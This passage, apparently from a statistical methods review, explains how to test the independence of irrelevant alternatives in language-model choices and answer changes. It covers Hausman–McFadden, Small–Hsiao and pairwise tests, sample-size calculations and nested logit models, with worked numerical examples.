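Pairwise comparisons alone can still show that a single utility for each option doesn't work. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If each model has one score, two models' results against other models imply how often one should beat the other. Llama 3 (70B) should have beaten the smaller Llama 3 (8B) in 60.3% of decisive votes, but it won 64.7%. Across comparisons between versions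 of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied.

Arena voters see only two answers at a time, so Bakshi and colleagues ran a separate test of IIA. They had four language models judge lists of three answers, some of which included a near-copy of another answer. With choices pooled over prompts, the near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled and shifted the log-odds by 0.10 nats. Within a prompt, the shift was smaller and was clear for only two of the four judges. Prompts that favour one version of a model tend to favour its other versions too, which can produce a shift in the pooled data, so the test needs to hold the prompt fixed.

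### Twelve language models and a dominated investment

In the portfolio experiments of *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster also tested IIA. Each of the 12 models chose between two investments, and then between the same two plus a third that had a lower expected return and a higher risk than both. The prompt swapped which investment carried which label, to cancel position effects. The shift in log-odds between the first two investments gives an index:

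IIA index = 2 / (1 + exp(|shift|))

The index is 1 if the third investment has no effect and approaches 0 as the shift grows. It ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 (31B) to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B). If each average came from a single typical shift, that shift would be about 2.7 nats for Gemma and 0.16 nats for Llama.

It would be wrong to conclude that Llama is 17 times more consistent. The index depends on the scale of the utilities, so a language model with weak preferences scores well. One that chose completely at random from every list would score a perfect 1. Dividing the shift by a model's coefficient on expected return, which measures that scale, expresses it in points of return:

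| Language model | IIA index | Implied shift (nats) | Scale (nats per point) | Shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.482 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 1.73 | 0.381 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 0.40 | 1.044 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.920 | 0.16 | 0.039 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), fine-tuned | 0.948 | 0.10 | 1.001 | 0.1 |

Adding the bad investment changes Llama's preferences by as much as four points of return, and Gemma's by less than two. By this measure, Llama drops from first to tenth among the 12 models and Gemma rises from last to third. The conversion is rough because an average index understates the average shift, but the ranking changes enough to show that the index alone isn't enough to compare models.

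The last row of the table shows the same thing. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama to follow a given utility function and ignore dominated options. The index rose only slightly, from 0.920 to 0.948, while the shift in points of return fell to about a fortieth of its original size.

Scale isn't the whole explanation, however. In further fine-tuning runs, the index fell from 0.948 to 0.496 as the scale rose from 1 to 4. It would have fallen only to about 0.80 if the shift had grown in proportion to the scale, so the larger scale came with a real loss of consistency.

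Noise is another reason for caution with some of the commercial models. Buchanan and Foster read the internal scores of the open models, but for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models they had to count repeated answers. The index does not correct for the noise this adds. With two equally attractive options and 50 answers for each of two option lists, it would average roughly 0.84 even if IIA held exactly. Mirrored prompts reduce this problem, but it gets worse when one option is more attractive than the other.

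Buchanan and Foster suggest that the failures of IIA come from sensitivity to position, because models that treat identical investments differently according to their label also tend to have a low IIA index. But Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the worst possible score on identical investments and one of the better IIA scores, and Gemma 2 (9B) had nearly the reverse. Both scores also fall as the scale rises, which could produce some of the correlation by itself.

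The models made all of these choices in a single token, without reasoning. In a side experiment, asking for an explanation before the choice increased the position effect in all four open models tested. This experiment did not test IIA, but it gives little reason to assume that reasoning makes choices less sensitive to how a prompt presents the options.

### Systems that satisfy IIA by design

A system satisfies IIA if it scores each option without seeing the others and then applies softmax. Rajput and colleagues tried a version of this with Jev by asking a separate yes/no question about each label. Adding labels changed the ratios between the "yes" probabilities by less than 0.02 nats. But the label with the highest "yes" probability was right 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's ordinary choice. With 128 options, its accuracy was 69%, compared with 85% for the ordinary choice.

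They also ran two local models as baselines. Kev-4B scores options independently, and adding one label moved its odds by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats. Its pooled clone shift was −0.56, close to the −0.69 that IIA predicts, so it also has the drawback with clones that IIA implies. The other baseline, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, saw all the labels in its prompt, and its odds moved by 0.70 to 1.10 nats. Jev falls between the two baselines.

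The loss of accuracy may come from how the yes/no version worked rather than from IIA itself. Teng and colleagues trained language models to score each option in a separate block of the prompt that can't attend to the other blocks. On five sets of questions, Gemma 4 (12B) reached 79.5% accuracy this way, compared with 80.4% when they trained it on ordinary lists. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 78.0% and 77.9%. None of the differences was significant.

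Teng and colleagues also confirmed the IIA failure in Jev with a harsher test. They tried ten irrelevant options for each question and counted how often at least one of them changed the answer from one original option to another. This happened for 10.9% of questions with Jev and 16.0% with Mercury Decide, another commercial system. With identical copies of the question, the rates were 5.1% and 1.5%, so nearly half of Jev's rate can't be attributed to the added options.

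Independent scoring is useful to a developer who can choose how a system scores its options. It doesn't describe language models that read the whole list and then reason about it, like the networks Jain and colleagues study.

### Adapting the test to changes of answer

No published study appears to have run this test on changes of answer. Jain and colleagues leave it to future work. Krishnamurthy and colleagues use the same kind of logit model for interacting language models, but keep the same three states throughout. The single-choice experiments provide most of the design, but they lack a current answer, which has to stay fixed while the option list changes.

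The simplest way to hold the current answer constant is to replay a conversation, as in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. To test IIA, the researcher would insert the same earlier reply and explanation before every version of the list. The explanation has to stay the same because *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found that inserting text in support of an answer made every language model more likely to keep that answer when there was no pressure. The reply should also state the answer in words. If it only gives the letter B, reordering the options would change the current answer even though the reply stays the same.

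It is harder to decide whether the first turn should also list the new option. If the option appears only in the second turn, its arrival may prompt the language model to reconsider. A control prompt can repeat the unchanged list at the same point. If the option appears in both turns, the conversation implies that the language model already considered and rejected it. The two versions correspond to different real situations, so it makes sense to run both.

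Peer messages should be identical for both option lists and mention only answers that appear on both. Clones need an extra control because a clone of B repeats B's content in the prompt, and repetition can itself be persuasive. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that models switched in 91.6% of cases when a wrong answer was stated once without a named speaker, compared with 51.3% when one named speaker stated it. To separate the effect of repetition from the effect of adding an option, another prompt could mention "three fifths" without offering it as an option.

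The choice of pairs matters more than in the single-choice tests, since one of the options may be sticky. These comparisons for a language model at B would distinguish several possibilities:

| Change to the list | Log-odds to compare | Shift under IIA | Shift under an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove C | A against B | 0 | +0.22 if B always keeps half the probability |
| Remove C | A against D | 0 | 0 if B always keeps half the probability |
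| Add a clone of B | A against B's original wording | 0 | +0.69 under choice by meaning |
| Add a clone of C | B against C's original wording | 0 | +0.69 under choice by meaning |
| Add a far option | Any pair | 0 | Any size, if utilities depend on the list |

The first two rows should be read together. If removing C changes the odds of A against B but not of A against D, the decision to keep B is probably separate from the choice among the other answers. A test that compared only A with D would miss this failure. The same comparisons should be run with A, C and D as the starting answer, because IIA could hold in one row of the transition matrix and fail in another.

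### How many answers does the test need?

When a system reports only its chosen answer, the researcher has to estimate the log-odds from counts. With n answers from a list, the variance of the log-odds between A and B is about v / n, where

v = 1/P(A) + 1/P(B)

For an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% significance level, the number of answers needed from each list is

n = 7.85 × (v₁ + v₂) / shift²

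where v₁ and v₂ are the values for the two lists. In the row from B, A has a probability of 0.30 and B of 0.50, so v₁ is 5.33. Adding a clone of B raises the figure to between 7.33 (under choice by meaning) and 8 (under IIA). To detect a clone shift of 0.35 nats, close to the one in Jev, the researcher needs between 810 and 855 answers from each list, or roughly 830. That is about 1,660 answers for one question and one current answer.

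Halving the shift to be detected quadruples the number of answers needed. Detecting the 0.22-nat change after removing C would take about 1,600 answers per list, and detecting a 0.10-nat shift from an option that attracts few answers would take about 8,400. If the true shift is zero, showing that it lies within ±0.10 nats would take about 9,100.

The test needs far fewer calls when it uses reported probabilities. The noise in one of Rajput and colleagues' comparisons was about 0.16 nats, so two comparisons, or eight calls, could detect a shift of 0.35 nats on one text. The reduction is smaller when a language model reasons before answering, because its reasoning varies between runs.

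A large sample from one question can't show whether other questions behave the same way. If the true shift varied between questions with a standard deviation of 0.4 nats, detecting an average shift of 0.35 nats would take at least 11 questions, even if the shift on each question were measured perfectly. It is usually better to spread the answers over many questions. A hundred questions, each with 30 answers from each of two option lists, would take 6,000 answers and also show how much the shift varies.

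These calculations are for one shift chosen in advance. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) proves that a test able to detect any kind of IIA failure needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of options. Testing only a few likely failures avoids this growth but leaves the others untested. For example, adding a clone of B doesn't show whether removing "don't know" would change the odds between A and C.

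## Testing IIA with transitions already collected

Sometimes the only data are old transitions that all come from the same option list, and nobody can rerun the prompts without C, for example because the provider has withdrawn the language model. IIA can still be tested on these transitions. If IIA holds and the weights in the row from B are 3, 5, 1 and 1 for A, B, C and D, the transitions from B that didn't end at C should split between A, B and D in the ratio 3 to 5 to 1, as if C had never been on the list. A logit model fitted only to the transitions that didn't end at C should therefore have the same coefficients as one fitted to all the transitions, apart from sampling error.

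### Refitting without one answer

Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, turned this comparison into what became the most widely used test of IIA. The journal *Econometrica* published the final version in 1984. The test has three steps:

1. Fit multinomial logit to all the transitions.
2. Delete every transition that ended at C, take C off the list, and fit again.
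3. Compare the coefficients that appear in both fits. C's own baseline utility drops out because the second fit can't estimate it.

For a single coefficient, the test statistic is

T = (refitted coefficient − original coefficient)² / (refitted variance − original variance)

Suppose the effect of peers is 0.80 in the first fit, with a variance of 0.010, and 1.10 in the second, with a variance of 0.022. Then T is 0.09 / 0.012 = 7.5. If the logit model were correct, T would exceed 3.84 in only 5% of large samples, so the test rejects the model.

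The test subtracts the variances, rather than adding them as one would for independent estimates, because the two fits share most of their data. The first fit uses all the information available, so if the model is correct, the second estimate equals the first plus unrelated noise with variance 0.022 − 0.010. Adding the variances would give T = 2.8 and miss the failure. With several coefficients, matrices of variances and covariances replace the single variances, and the cut-off rises with the number of coefficients compared, reaching 12.6 for six.

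Hausman and McFadden tried the test on 1,408 American households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or none. When they dropped the households without a dryer, the coefficient on running costs nearly tripled, from −0.013 to −0.036, and T was 20.9 for six coefficients. When they dropped the households with electric dryers instead, the coefficient changed sign and T was 94.1. Both tests strongly reject the model, but Hausman and McFadden warn that a rejection can mean that IIA fails, that the utility contains the wrong variables, or both.

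A language model's answers could easily produce a rejection of the second kind. Suppose peers who give a specific answer add 2 to its utility, while peers who say "don't know" add only 0.5 to the utility of "don't know". If the model has a single peer coefficient, its estimate will fall between these two values. When the model is refitted without the transitions to "don't know", the estimate rises to 2. With enough data the test will reject IIA, even though IIA holds exactly and a second peer coefficient would fix the model.

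### What can a fixed list reveal?

Paul Allison, a sociologist who writes for the training company Statistical Horizons, long distrusted tests of this kind. Ross Perot was on the ballot in every state in the 1992 US presidential election, so deleting his voters from the data doesn't show how the others would have voted without him. Allison eventually accepted that the tests can detect something, but only because the utility function limits how the probabilities may vary between conditions.

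In an invented example, a language model whose current answer is B keeps that answer half the time, whatever the circumstances. The rest of the time, it chooses among all the answers, with weights of 3 for A and 1 for each other answer. Unanimous peers add 2 to the utility of the answer they give.

| Peers' answers | Next: A | Next: B | Next: C | Next: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No peers | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
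| All A | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When the peers all answer A, the log-odds of A against D rise by 2, but the log-odds of A against B rise by only 0.68. In a logit model with one peer coefficient, the two rises must be equal. The estimated coefficient is below 2 when the model is fitted to all the transitions and 2 when the transitions to B are left out, so the Hausman–McFadden test can detect the difference.

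The same table also fits a multinomial logit model in which peers have less effect on the choice between A and the current answer. Unlike the first model, this one satisfies IIA. Their predictions differ only for lists that nobody has tried. If the prompt had no peers and left out C, the probability of A would be 0.30 in the first model and 0.27 in the second. We can tell from the log that one peer coefficient isn't enough, but not which of the two models is right.

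Rouwendal (2017), in *Specification Tests for The Multinomial Logit Model Revisited*, proves that if every option has its own constant in the utility, multinomial logit can't be told apart from more general random utility models with additive noise. In that case, the Hausman–McFadden test and related tests detect errors only in the fixed part of the utility, not in the noise.

If every cell of the transition matrix has its own parameter, dropping an answer and refitting the model cannot reveal a violation of IIA. Suppose that of 1,000 transitions from B, 300 end at A, 500 at B, 100 at C and 100 at D. The estimated log-odds of A against B are ln(300/500) with or without the transitions to C. The software may then report a statistic of zero and a p-value of 1, but this is not evidence for IIA, because the estimates would match even if IIA were false.

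Seshadri and Ugander reach the same conclusion for choices without any explanatory variables. They draw a graph that links each option to every list that contains it. If the graph has no loop, every possible set of choice probabilities satisfies IIA, so testing it is meaningless. A loop requires more than one list, and two lists that share at least two options are enough to create one.

### Comparing likelihoods

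The oldest test of this family, by McFadden, Train and Tye, compares likelihoods instead of coefficients. It takes the transitions that didn't end at C, computes their log-likelihood with the refitted coefficients and again with the original ones, and doubles the difference. The usual cut-offs are correct only if the difference between the two sets of coefficients has the same variance as the refitted coefficients, which is 0.022 in the worked example. Because the two fits share data, the variance of the difference is actually 0.012. This makes the statistic too small, about 0.09 / 0.022 = 4.1, compared with 7.5 for the Hausman–McFadden test.

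Joel Horowitz proposed estimating the original coefficients on one random half of the data and the refitted ones on the other. This makes the statistic too large. Halving the data doubles each variance, to 0.020 and 0.044. Because the two estimates are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum, 0.064, but the test assumes 0.044.

Kenneth Small and Cheng Hsiao found a compromise in 1985:

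1. Split the data at random into two halves and fit the full model to each.
2. Average the two sets of coefficients, with a weight of 0.71 (1/√2) on the first half and 0.29 on the second.
3. In the second half only, delete the transitions to C and refit.
4. On these remaining transitions, double the difference in log-likelihood between the refitted and the averaged coefficients.

With these weights, the variance of the gap is exactly 0.044, as the test assumes. If the log-likelihood is −410.0 with the averaged coefficient and −406.5 with the refitted one, the statistic is 7.0, which is above 3.84. A rejection can mean the same two things as in the Hausman–McFadden test. The result also depends on the random split, so another researcher with the same data can get a different answer.

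### Testing against a specific alternative

A researcher who suspects a particular failure of IIA can add a term for it to the model and check whether the fit improves. For example, support for one answer can be allowed to change the utilities of the others, as in universal logit. In the running example, the share of peers at A raises A's utility. The researcher adds one coefficient for the effect of that share on B's utility and another for its effect on C's, with "don't know" as the reference. If twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds 5.99, the researcher can reject the simpler model at the 5% level. This would mean that peers who support A also change the balance among the other answers, but it wouldn't show what happens when an answer is removed from the list.

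Another way is to fit a nested logit model in which, say, the two wrong answers B and C share part of their noise. The model has one extra parameter, λ, which is 1 if their noise is independent and falls towards 0 as they become perfect substitutes. There are two common ways to test whether λ is 1:

- The likelihood-ratio test fits both models and doubles the difference in their log-likelihoods.
- The Wald test fits only the nested model and divides (λ − 1)² by the variance of λ.

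The likelihood-ratio and Wald tests both use a cut-off of 3.84. Hausman and McFadden put electric and gas clothes dryers in one group and estimated λ at 0.364. The likelihood-ratio statistic was 6.8 and the Wald statistic was 26.7, so multinomial logit fails both tests.

Rejecting IIA doesn't show that the grouping is right. When Hausman and McFadden grouped gas dryers with "no dryer", which makes little sense, the Wald statistic rose to 529. The fitting routine had not found the maximum, so the likelihood-ratio statistic was negative, which should be impossible. Researchers should therefore compare several groupings and distrust any with a lower log-likelihood than plain logit.

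Hausman and McFadden also calculated how often each test would detect a nested logit model from 1,000 choices between three options. The tests rejected multinomial logit in 23% to 30% of samples with λ at 0.9, and in 75% to 82% with λ at 0.8. Even these rates depend on a strong assumption, because in this setup multinomial logit predicts equal shares for options 2 and 3, while the nested model makes them unequal. The tests were detecting the unequal shares, and adding one constant to the utility would have let multinomial logit fit the shares perfectly.

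*Information matrix tests for multinomial logit models* develops a test for coefficients that vary between questions or agents, which needs only the ordinary logit fit. The test compares two calculations of the precision of the estimates, one from the curvature of the log-likelihood and one from the variation in its slope between records. The two should agree if the model is correct. Unmodelled variation in the coefficients makes them differ, so a rejection points towards mixed logit.

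### Error rates in simulations

All these cut-offs are exact only for infinitely large samples, so researchers check the tests by simulating data from a model in which IIA is true and counting how often each test wrongly rejects it. Fry and Harris (1993), in *A Monte Carlo Study of Tests for the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives*, did this for three options and 1,000 choices. At a nominal rate of 5%, the McFadden, Train and Tye test never rejected IIA in 1,000 samples, and Horowitz's version rejected it in about 26%. Small and Hsiao's test rejected it in 5% to 6%, close to the nominal rate, and the Hausman–McFadden test in 8% to 9%.

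In *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, Cheng and Long (2007) ran further simulations of the three best-known tests and called tests that drop an option "unsatisfactory for applied work". Seshadri and Ugander report that the tests often rejected IIA when it was true, even in extremely large samples, and often failed to reject it when it was false. Nicholas (2006), on a mailing list for users of the statistics program Stata, says J. Scott Long and Jeremy Freese concluded from this work that multinomial logit should be used only when the outcomes are clearly distinct.

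Fok and Paap (2019), in *New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models*, propose a test that needs neither a random split nor a decision about which option to drop. If multinomial logit is correct, the records that ended at A or B follow a two-option logit model, and so do the records for every other pair. Four answers make six pairs, more than are needed to estimate the coefficients. The test checks whether one set of coefficients can fit all six pairs at once. Fok and Paap compared it with the older tests on four options and 10,000 simulated samples of 1,000 choices each:

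| Test (nominal rate 5%) | Rejects when logit is true | Detects nested logit | Detects mixed logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausman–McFadden | 15% | 25% | 7% |
| Small–Hsiao | 6% | 10% | 5% |
| Fok and Paap, all pairs | 5% | 80% | 16% |

The last two columns use adjusted cut-offs that give every test a false rejection rate of 5%, so a detection rate of 5% is no better than chance. The Small–Hsiao test detects mixed logit at only that rate. The pairwise test is clearly the best of the three, but with 1,000 choices it still misses mixed logit in five samples out of six. With 10,000 choices, it detects mixed logit in 66% of samples. Failing to reject IIA with a few hundred transitions is therefore very little evidence that IIA holds.

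The Hausman–McFadden statistic can also be negative. In theory the refitted coefficients are always less precise than the original ones, but their estimated variances can still be smaller. If the estimated variances in the worked example were 0.022 for the refit and 0.024 for the original, the statistic would be T = 0.09 / (0.022 − 0.024) = −45. According to Fry and Harris, the 1984 article suggests that a negative value supports IIA. That is hard to accept when the coefficient has moved from 0.80 to 1.10. Vijverberg's *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test* attributes negative values to an improper variance matrix and points out that the same error can invalidate the test when the statistic is positive.

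### Which answer to drop

A log with four possible answers allows at least four versions of the Hausman–McFadden test, and they can give different results. Fry and Harris's *Testing for Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives* reports that the result on real data depended on both the test and the version of it used.

In one of Fry and Harris's simulations, half of the choosers always took option 3 and the rest followed multinomial logit. This resembles a language model that often keeps its current answer whatever the alternatives are. With 1,000 choices and adjusted cut-offs, the Hausman–McFadden test detected the mixture in 94% of samples when it dropped option 3, but in only 9% when it dropped option 2 and 5% when it dropped option 1. This makes sense because dropping option 3 leaves only choices that follow multinomial logit. So in the row from B, the most informative answer to drop is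 probably B itself.

Even that version was erratic. With 500 choices, it detected the same failure in 0.2% of samples. Fry and Harris blame the test's poor performance partly on frequent negative values.

A researcher who runs all four versions and reports the most striking result will reject IIA too often. A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance level by four, which raises the cut-off for a single coefficient from 3.84 to about 6.2. The 7.5 in the worked example would still exceed it. *The Size and Power Properties of Combining Choice Set Partition Tests* (Brooks, Fry and Harris, 1995) instead recommends running every version of the McFadden, Train and Tye test and rejecting IIA if any of them rejects. This works because each version hardly ever rejects on its own. But *Combining Choice Set Partition Tests for the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives Property* reports that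 with four options, most combined tests have the wrong error rate, and the exception is a version of Small and Hsiao's test.

### Many answers to the same question

Hausman and McFadden derived their variance formula for a random sample of independent choices. In a log with many similar answers to each question, the reported variances are too small, as they would be for any logit fit to such data. Subtracting the original fit's variance from the refit's also no longer gives the variance of the difference between their estimates, because the original fit is no longer efficient and its error is correlated with the extra error in the refit.

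The remedy is to resample whole questions, run both fits on each resample, and estimate the variance of the difference directly. If the differences have a variance of 0.030, the statistic in the worked example falls from 7.5 to 0.09 / 0.030 = 3.0, and the test no longer rejects IIA. A variance estimated this way can't be negative, so the statistic can't be either. Small and Hsiao's test should likewise keep all of a question's transitions in the same half.

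This procedure needs a fair number of questions. Jain and colleagues' log has only five, which is too few to resample, and its 150 interactions are fewer than the choices in any of the simulations above. A non-significant IIA test on that log would be almost no evidence that IIA holds.

Resampling corrects the error rate but doesn't explain a rejection, which could still come from pooling questions with different utilities.

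### Logs with more than one option list

Some logs contain several option lists by accident, for instance when a developer added "don't know" to a prompt halfway through a project. These logs allow a real test of IIA, as long as the rest of the wording didn't change at the same time. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues, 2025) develops two methods for such data. In the study, people saw a picture of a food, called the target, and chose the most similar food from three or four others. The target plays the same role as the current answer in a transition, so IIA applies only to choices that share a target.

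The first method is a goodness-of-fit test. It gives each option one score per target, fits the scores to all the lists together, and compares the predicted counts with the observed ones:

D = sum over lists and options of (observed count − predicted count)² / predicted count

For each target in one of their surveys, people saw a list of four foods and the four shorter lists made by leaving out one food at a time. These lists have 3 + 4 × 2 = 11 free probabilities, and IIA allows three free scores, so the test has eight degrees of freedom per target. Summing D over targets gives a single test of the whole dataset. For a language model, the researcher would sum D over current answers.

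The second method is Bayesian and starts from a prior distribution for the scores. It repeatedly draws a set of scores from the posterior distribution, simulates new choices from them, and calculates D for both the simulated and the real choices. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the simulated D is at least as large as the real one. A small p-value means that data generated under IIA are rarely as irregular as the real data.

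Corrêa and colleagues ran one survey with pairs of lists that they had designed to produce violations, and another with 100 targets and randomly chosen foods. The designed survey had 207 participants, and each question in the random one received about 30 answers. Both methods rejected IIA in both surveys:

| Survey | Goodness-of-fit p-value | Bayesian p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Designed lists | 0.000015 | 0.041 |
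| Random lists | 0.00002 | 0.0056 |

In the clearest case, people chose between a kiwi, a raspberry and a third food. More of them chose the kiwi when the third food was a strawberry, and more chose the raspberry when it was a pear.

To measure the size of the violations, Corrêa and colleagues used the Bayesian model, adding a random shift to each option's score in each list and estimating the standard deviation of the shifts. It was 0.29 for the designed lists and 0.21 for the random ones, compared with about 0.05 for simulated data that satisfied IIA. In both surveys it was about 14% of the spread of the scores. Shifts with a standard deviation of 0.21 typically change the log-odds between two options by about 0.30 nats. The similar result for random lists matters more than the p-values, because it suggests that violations aren't confined to lists built to produce them.

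A mixture of people with different tastes could produce the same violations. To check this, Corrêa and colleagues measured how surprising each participant's answers were, given everyone's answers, and compared the most and least surprising participants. The gap was larger than expected from a uniform population (p = 0.03), but not after they removed one outlier (p = 0.27). They conclude that the violations probably come from the lists. This evidence is limited because the check is good at finding a few unusual people but poor at finding two large groups. If half the participants matched foods by colour and half by ingredients, both groups' answers could be about equally surprising, and the check would miss the difference.

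The amount of data needed depends on how many lists the test has to cover. Seshadri and Ugander prove that for the worst kind of violation, it grows at least as fast as the square root of the combined length of all the lists, if the lists overlap in a regular way. If the test covers every possible list, going from 10 to 20 options multiplies this minimum by about 45. If it covers only pairs, the minimum grows roughly in proportion to the number of options, so it roughly doubles. Even the best possible test needs this much data, and an actual test may need far more. These minimums also assume that every list appears in the data, since no test can detect a violation that occurs only in a list nobody has used.

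## Nested logit: when some answers are close substitutes

When a test on several option lists rejects IIA, the way the odds change shows which model to try next. Nested logit is suitable when an added answer takes probability mainly from a known group of answers, and the odds between any two answers in that group stay the same whatever else is on the list.

Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021), in *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit*, define two options as similar if IIA holds between them on every list. For a language model that currently answers B, if removing C changes the odds of A against B but never the odds of A against D, then A and D belong in the same nest and B belongs in a different one.

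### Noise that a group shares

Multinomial logit gives every answer its own independent Gumbel noise. Nested logit splits the noise into two parts:

total for answer j = V_j + η + λε_j

Here ε_j is an independent standard Gumbel draw for each answer, and η is a single draw shared by all the answers in a group. The dissimilarity parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. When λ is 1, η is zero and the model is multinomial logit. As λ approaches 0, nearly all the noise is shared.

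The formulas below require η + λε_j to be standard Gumbel noise again, so η must have a particular distribution. Ben-Akiva and Lerman conjectured in their 1985 textbook that such a distribution exists, and Galichon (2019) proves it in two lines in *On the representation of the nested logit model*. Galichon also shows that the correlation between two answers' noise is 1 − λ², though readers often assume it is 1 − λ. When λ is 0.5, the correlation is 0.75.

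The probabilities follow in four steps:

1. Within a group, η raises every total by the same amount, so it can't affect which answer is highest. Dividing what remains by λ gives V_j/λ + ε_j, which is multinomial logit with larger utilities. An answer's share of its group is therefore exp(V_j/λ) / (sum of exp(V_k/λ) over the group).
2. The highest of several Gumbel totals behaves like a single Gumbel draw shifted up by the logarithm of the summed weights. This shift is the group's inclusive value, I = ln(sum of exp(V_k/λ) over the group). The group's best total is then λI + η + λε.
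3. Since η + λε is standard Gumbel noise and independent between groups, the groups compete as options in a multinomial logit with utilities λI. The probability of a group is exp(λI) / (sum of exp(λI) over all groups).
4. The probability of an answer is its group's probability times its share of the group.

A group with one member has I = V/λ, so λI is just V and λ drops out.

McFadden's 1978 paper *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* derived the same formulas from a wider family of models that allow dependent noise. He applied them to housing, where dwellings in the same community share features that the analyst doesn't observe. Writing the formulas as a choice in two stages is convenient, but they don't require a language model to choose a group before it chooses an answer. Nested logit compares all the totals at once.

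### Which answers belong together?

At least three groupings are plausible for changes of answer. The most obvious one groups different wordings of the same answer, such as "60%" and "three fifths", with λ close to 0.

Another grouping puts the committed answers A, B and C in one group and "don't know" in another. This makes sense if part of the prompt, such as a warning about mistakes, changes how likely the language model is to commit to an answer.

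A third grouping separates the current answer from all the switches. If the current answer is B, a message that makes the language model doubt it may help A, C and D alike, so their noise would be correlated. This grouping has no close counterpart in single choices, because the groups change with the current answer. In the row from A, for example, B is grouped with C and D.

With this third grouping and λ set to 0.5 for the switches, utilities of 0.55 for A, 0.80 for B (including its bonus as the current answer) and zero for C and D reproduce the row from B in the running example. Dividing the switches' utilities by 0.5 and taking exponentials gives 3, 1 and 1, which sum to 5. The group's weight is the square root of 5, or 2.24, and B's weight is also 2.24. The language model therefore stays at B half the time and otherwise switches to A, C or D in the ratio 3 to 1 to 1.

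Removing C lowers the sum for the switches from 5 to 4 and the group's weight from 2.24 to 2. B's probability becomes 2.24 / 4.24, or 0.528. Of the remaining 0.472, A gets three quarters (0.354) and D gets one quarter (0.118). As λ approaches 0, the predictions approach the "stay or go" pattern, in which B keeps half the probability whatever the alternatives are.

The groupings make different predictions about which odds will change:

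| Grouping (λ = 0.5), with C removed | A | B | D | Odds of A against B | Odds of A against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (multinomial logit) | 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.111 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Current answer / switches | 0.354 | 0.528 | 0.118 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| Committed answers / "don't know" | 0.335 | 0.559 | 0.105 | 0.60 | 3.2 |
| Wrong answers B and C together | 0.317 | 0.578 | 0.106 | 0.55 | 3.0 |

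If the odds of A against B rise when C is removed, the two switches, A and C, probably belong in the same nest. If those odds fall, B and C are the closer substitutes. These changes are small, though. The rise from 0.60 to 0.67 is 0.11 nats in log odds, and detecting it would take about 6,300 counted answers from each list.

Removing "don't know" from the list can't test whether the committed answers belong in one group, because the remaining answers are all in that group and their relative odds don't change when it is removed, whatever the value of λ.

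### IIA within each group

Nested logit keeps IIA among the members of a group, so a badly chosen group can make the errors caused by IIA worse. Suppose the prompt lists a clone of C, and the modeller groups it with the other switches. With λ at 0.5, the predicted probability of moving from B to A falls from 0.30 to 0.26, compared with 0.27 under multinomial logit. Although the clone adds nothing new to the choice, it takes more probability from A and less from B than it would under multinomial logit.

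The remedy is to put C and its clone in a subgroup within the switches, with its own λ close to 0. A's probability then stays near 0.30. According to *Tests for the consistency of three-level nested logit models with utility maximization* (Gil-Moltó and Hole, 2003), such a model agrees with utility maximization for every possible set of utilities only if the subgroup's λ is no greater than the larger group's. This means the wordings of C must be at least as close to each other as C is to A.

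IIA within groups also doesn't imply nested logit. Kovach and Tserenjigmid show that a broader class of models has the two properties that textbooks use to describe nested logit. The odds between two answers in the same group don't depend on any other answers, and the odds between answers from two different groups don't depend on changes in a third group. Nested logit also requires each group's weight to be a fixed power of the sum of its answers' weights. In one of their counterexamples, the most eye-catching member alone determines how much attention the group gets. A language model could behave like this if one vividly worded option made it more likely to choose a topic, but it then chose a plainer answer on that topic.

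### A rough λ for paraphrases

The only data from an AI system that bear on λ come from Jev, the commercial decision model that received a paraphrase of the strongest wrong answer. Put the wrong answer B and its paraphrase in one group and the right answer A in another. Let s be the original wording's share of its group once the paraphrase is on the list. Adding the paraphrase multiplies the sum inside the group by 1/s, and the group's weight by 1/s raised to the power λ. The two shifts in log-odds are therefore

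pairwise shift (A against the original wording) = −(1 − λ) ln s

pooled shift (A against both wordings) = λ ln s

If two wordings are equally attractive, s is 1/2. The formulas then give the same predictions as IIA when λ is 1, and their predictions approach those of choice by meaning as λ approaches 0.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* reports average shifts of +0.365 and −0.110. Their difference, 0.475, equals −ln s, so s is about 0.62. Dividing 0.110 by 0.475 gives a λ of about 0.23. On this reading, the paraphrases are close but imperfect substitutes for the original wording.

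This calculation is only an illustration. Rajput and colleagues didn't fit nested logit and list it as future work. Two parameters will fit almost any two numbers, so the fit is no evidence that nested logit is right. The estimate of λ is also imprecise. It ranges from 0.13 to 0.34 as the pooled shift moves across its 95% interval with s held fixed. Their paper uses the letter λ for the substitution fraction instead.

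Adding a second paraphrase would test the nested logit model. If it were as attractive as the first, the model with these values would predict a pairwise shift of +0.61 and a pooled shift of −0.18, with no parameters left to fit. The test would still cover only single choices, though. A language model that has already answered "60%" may favour that exact wording when it answers again, which would raise s and could also change λ.

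### Estimating λ

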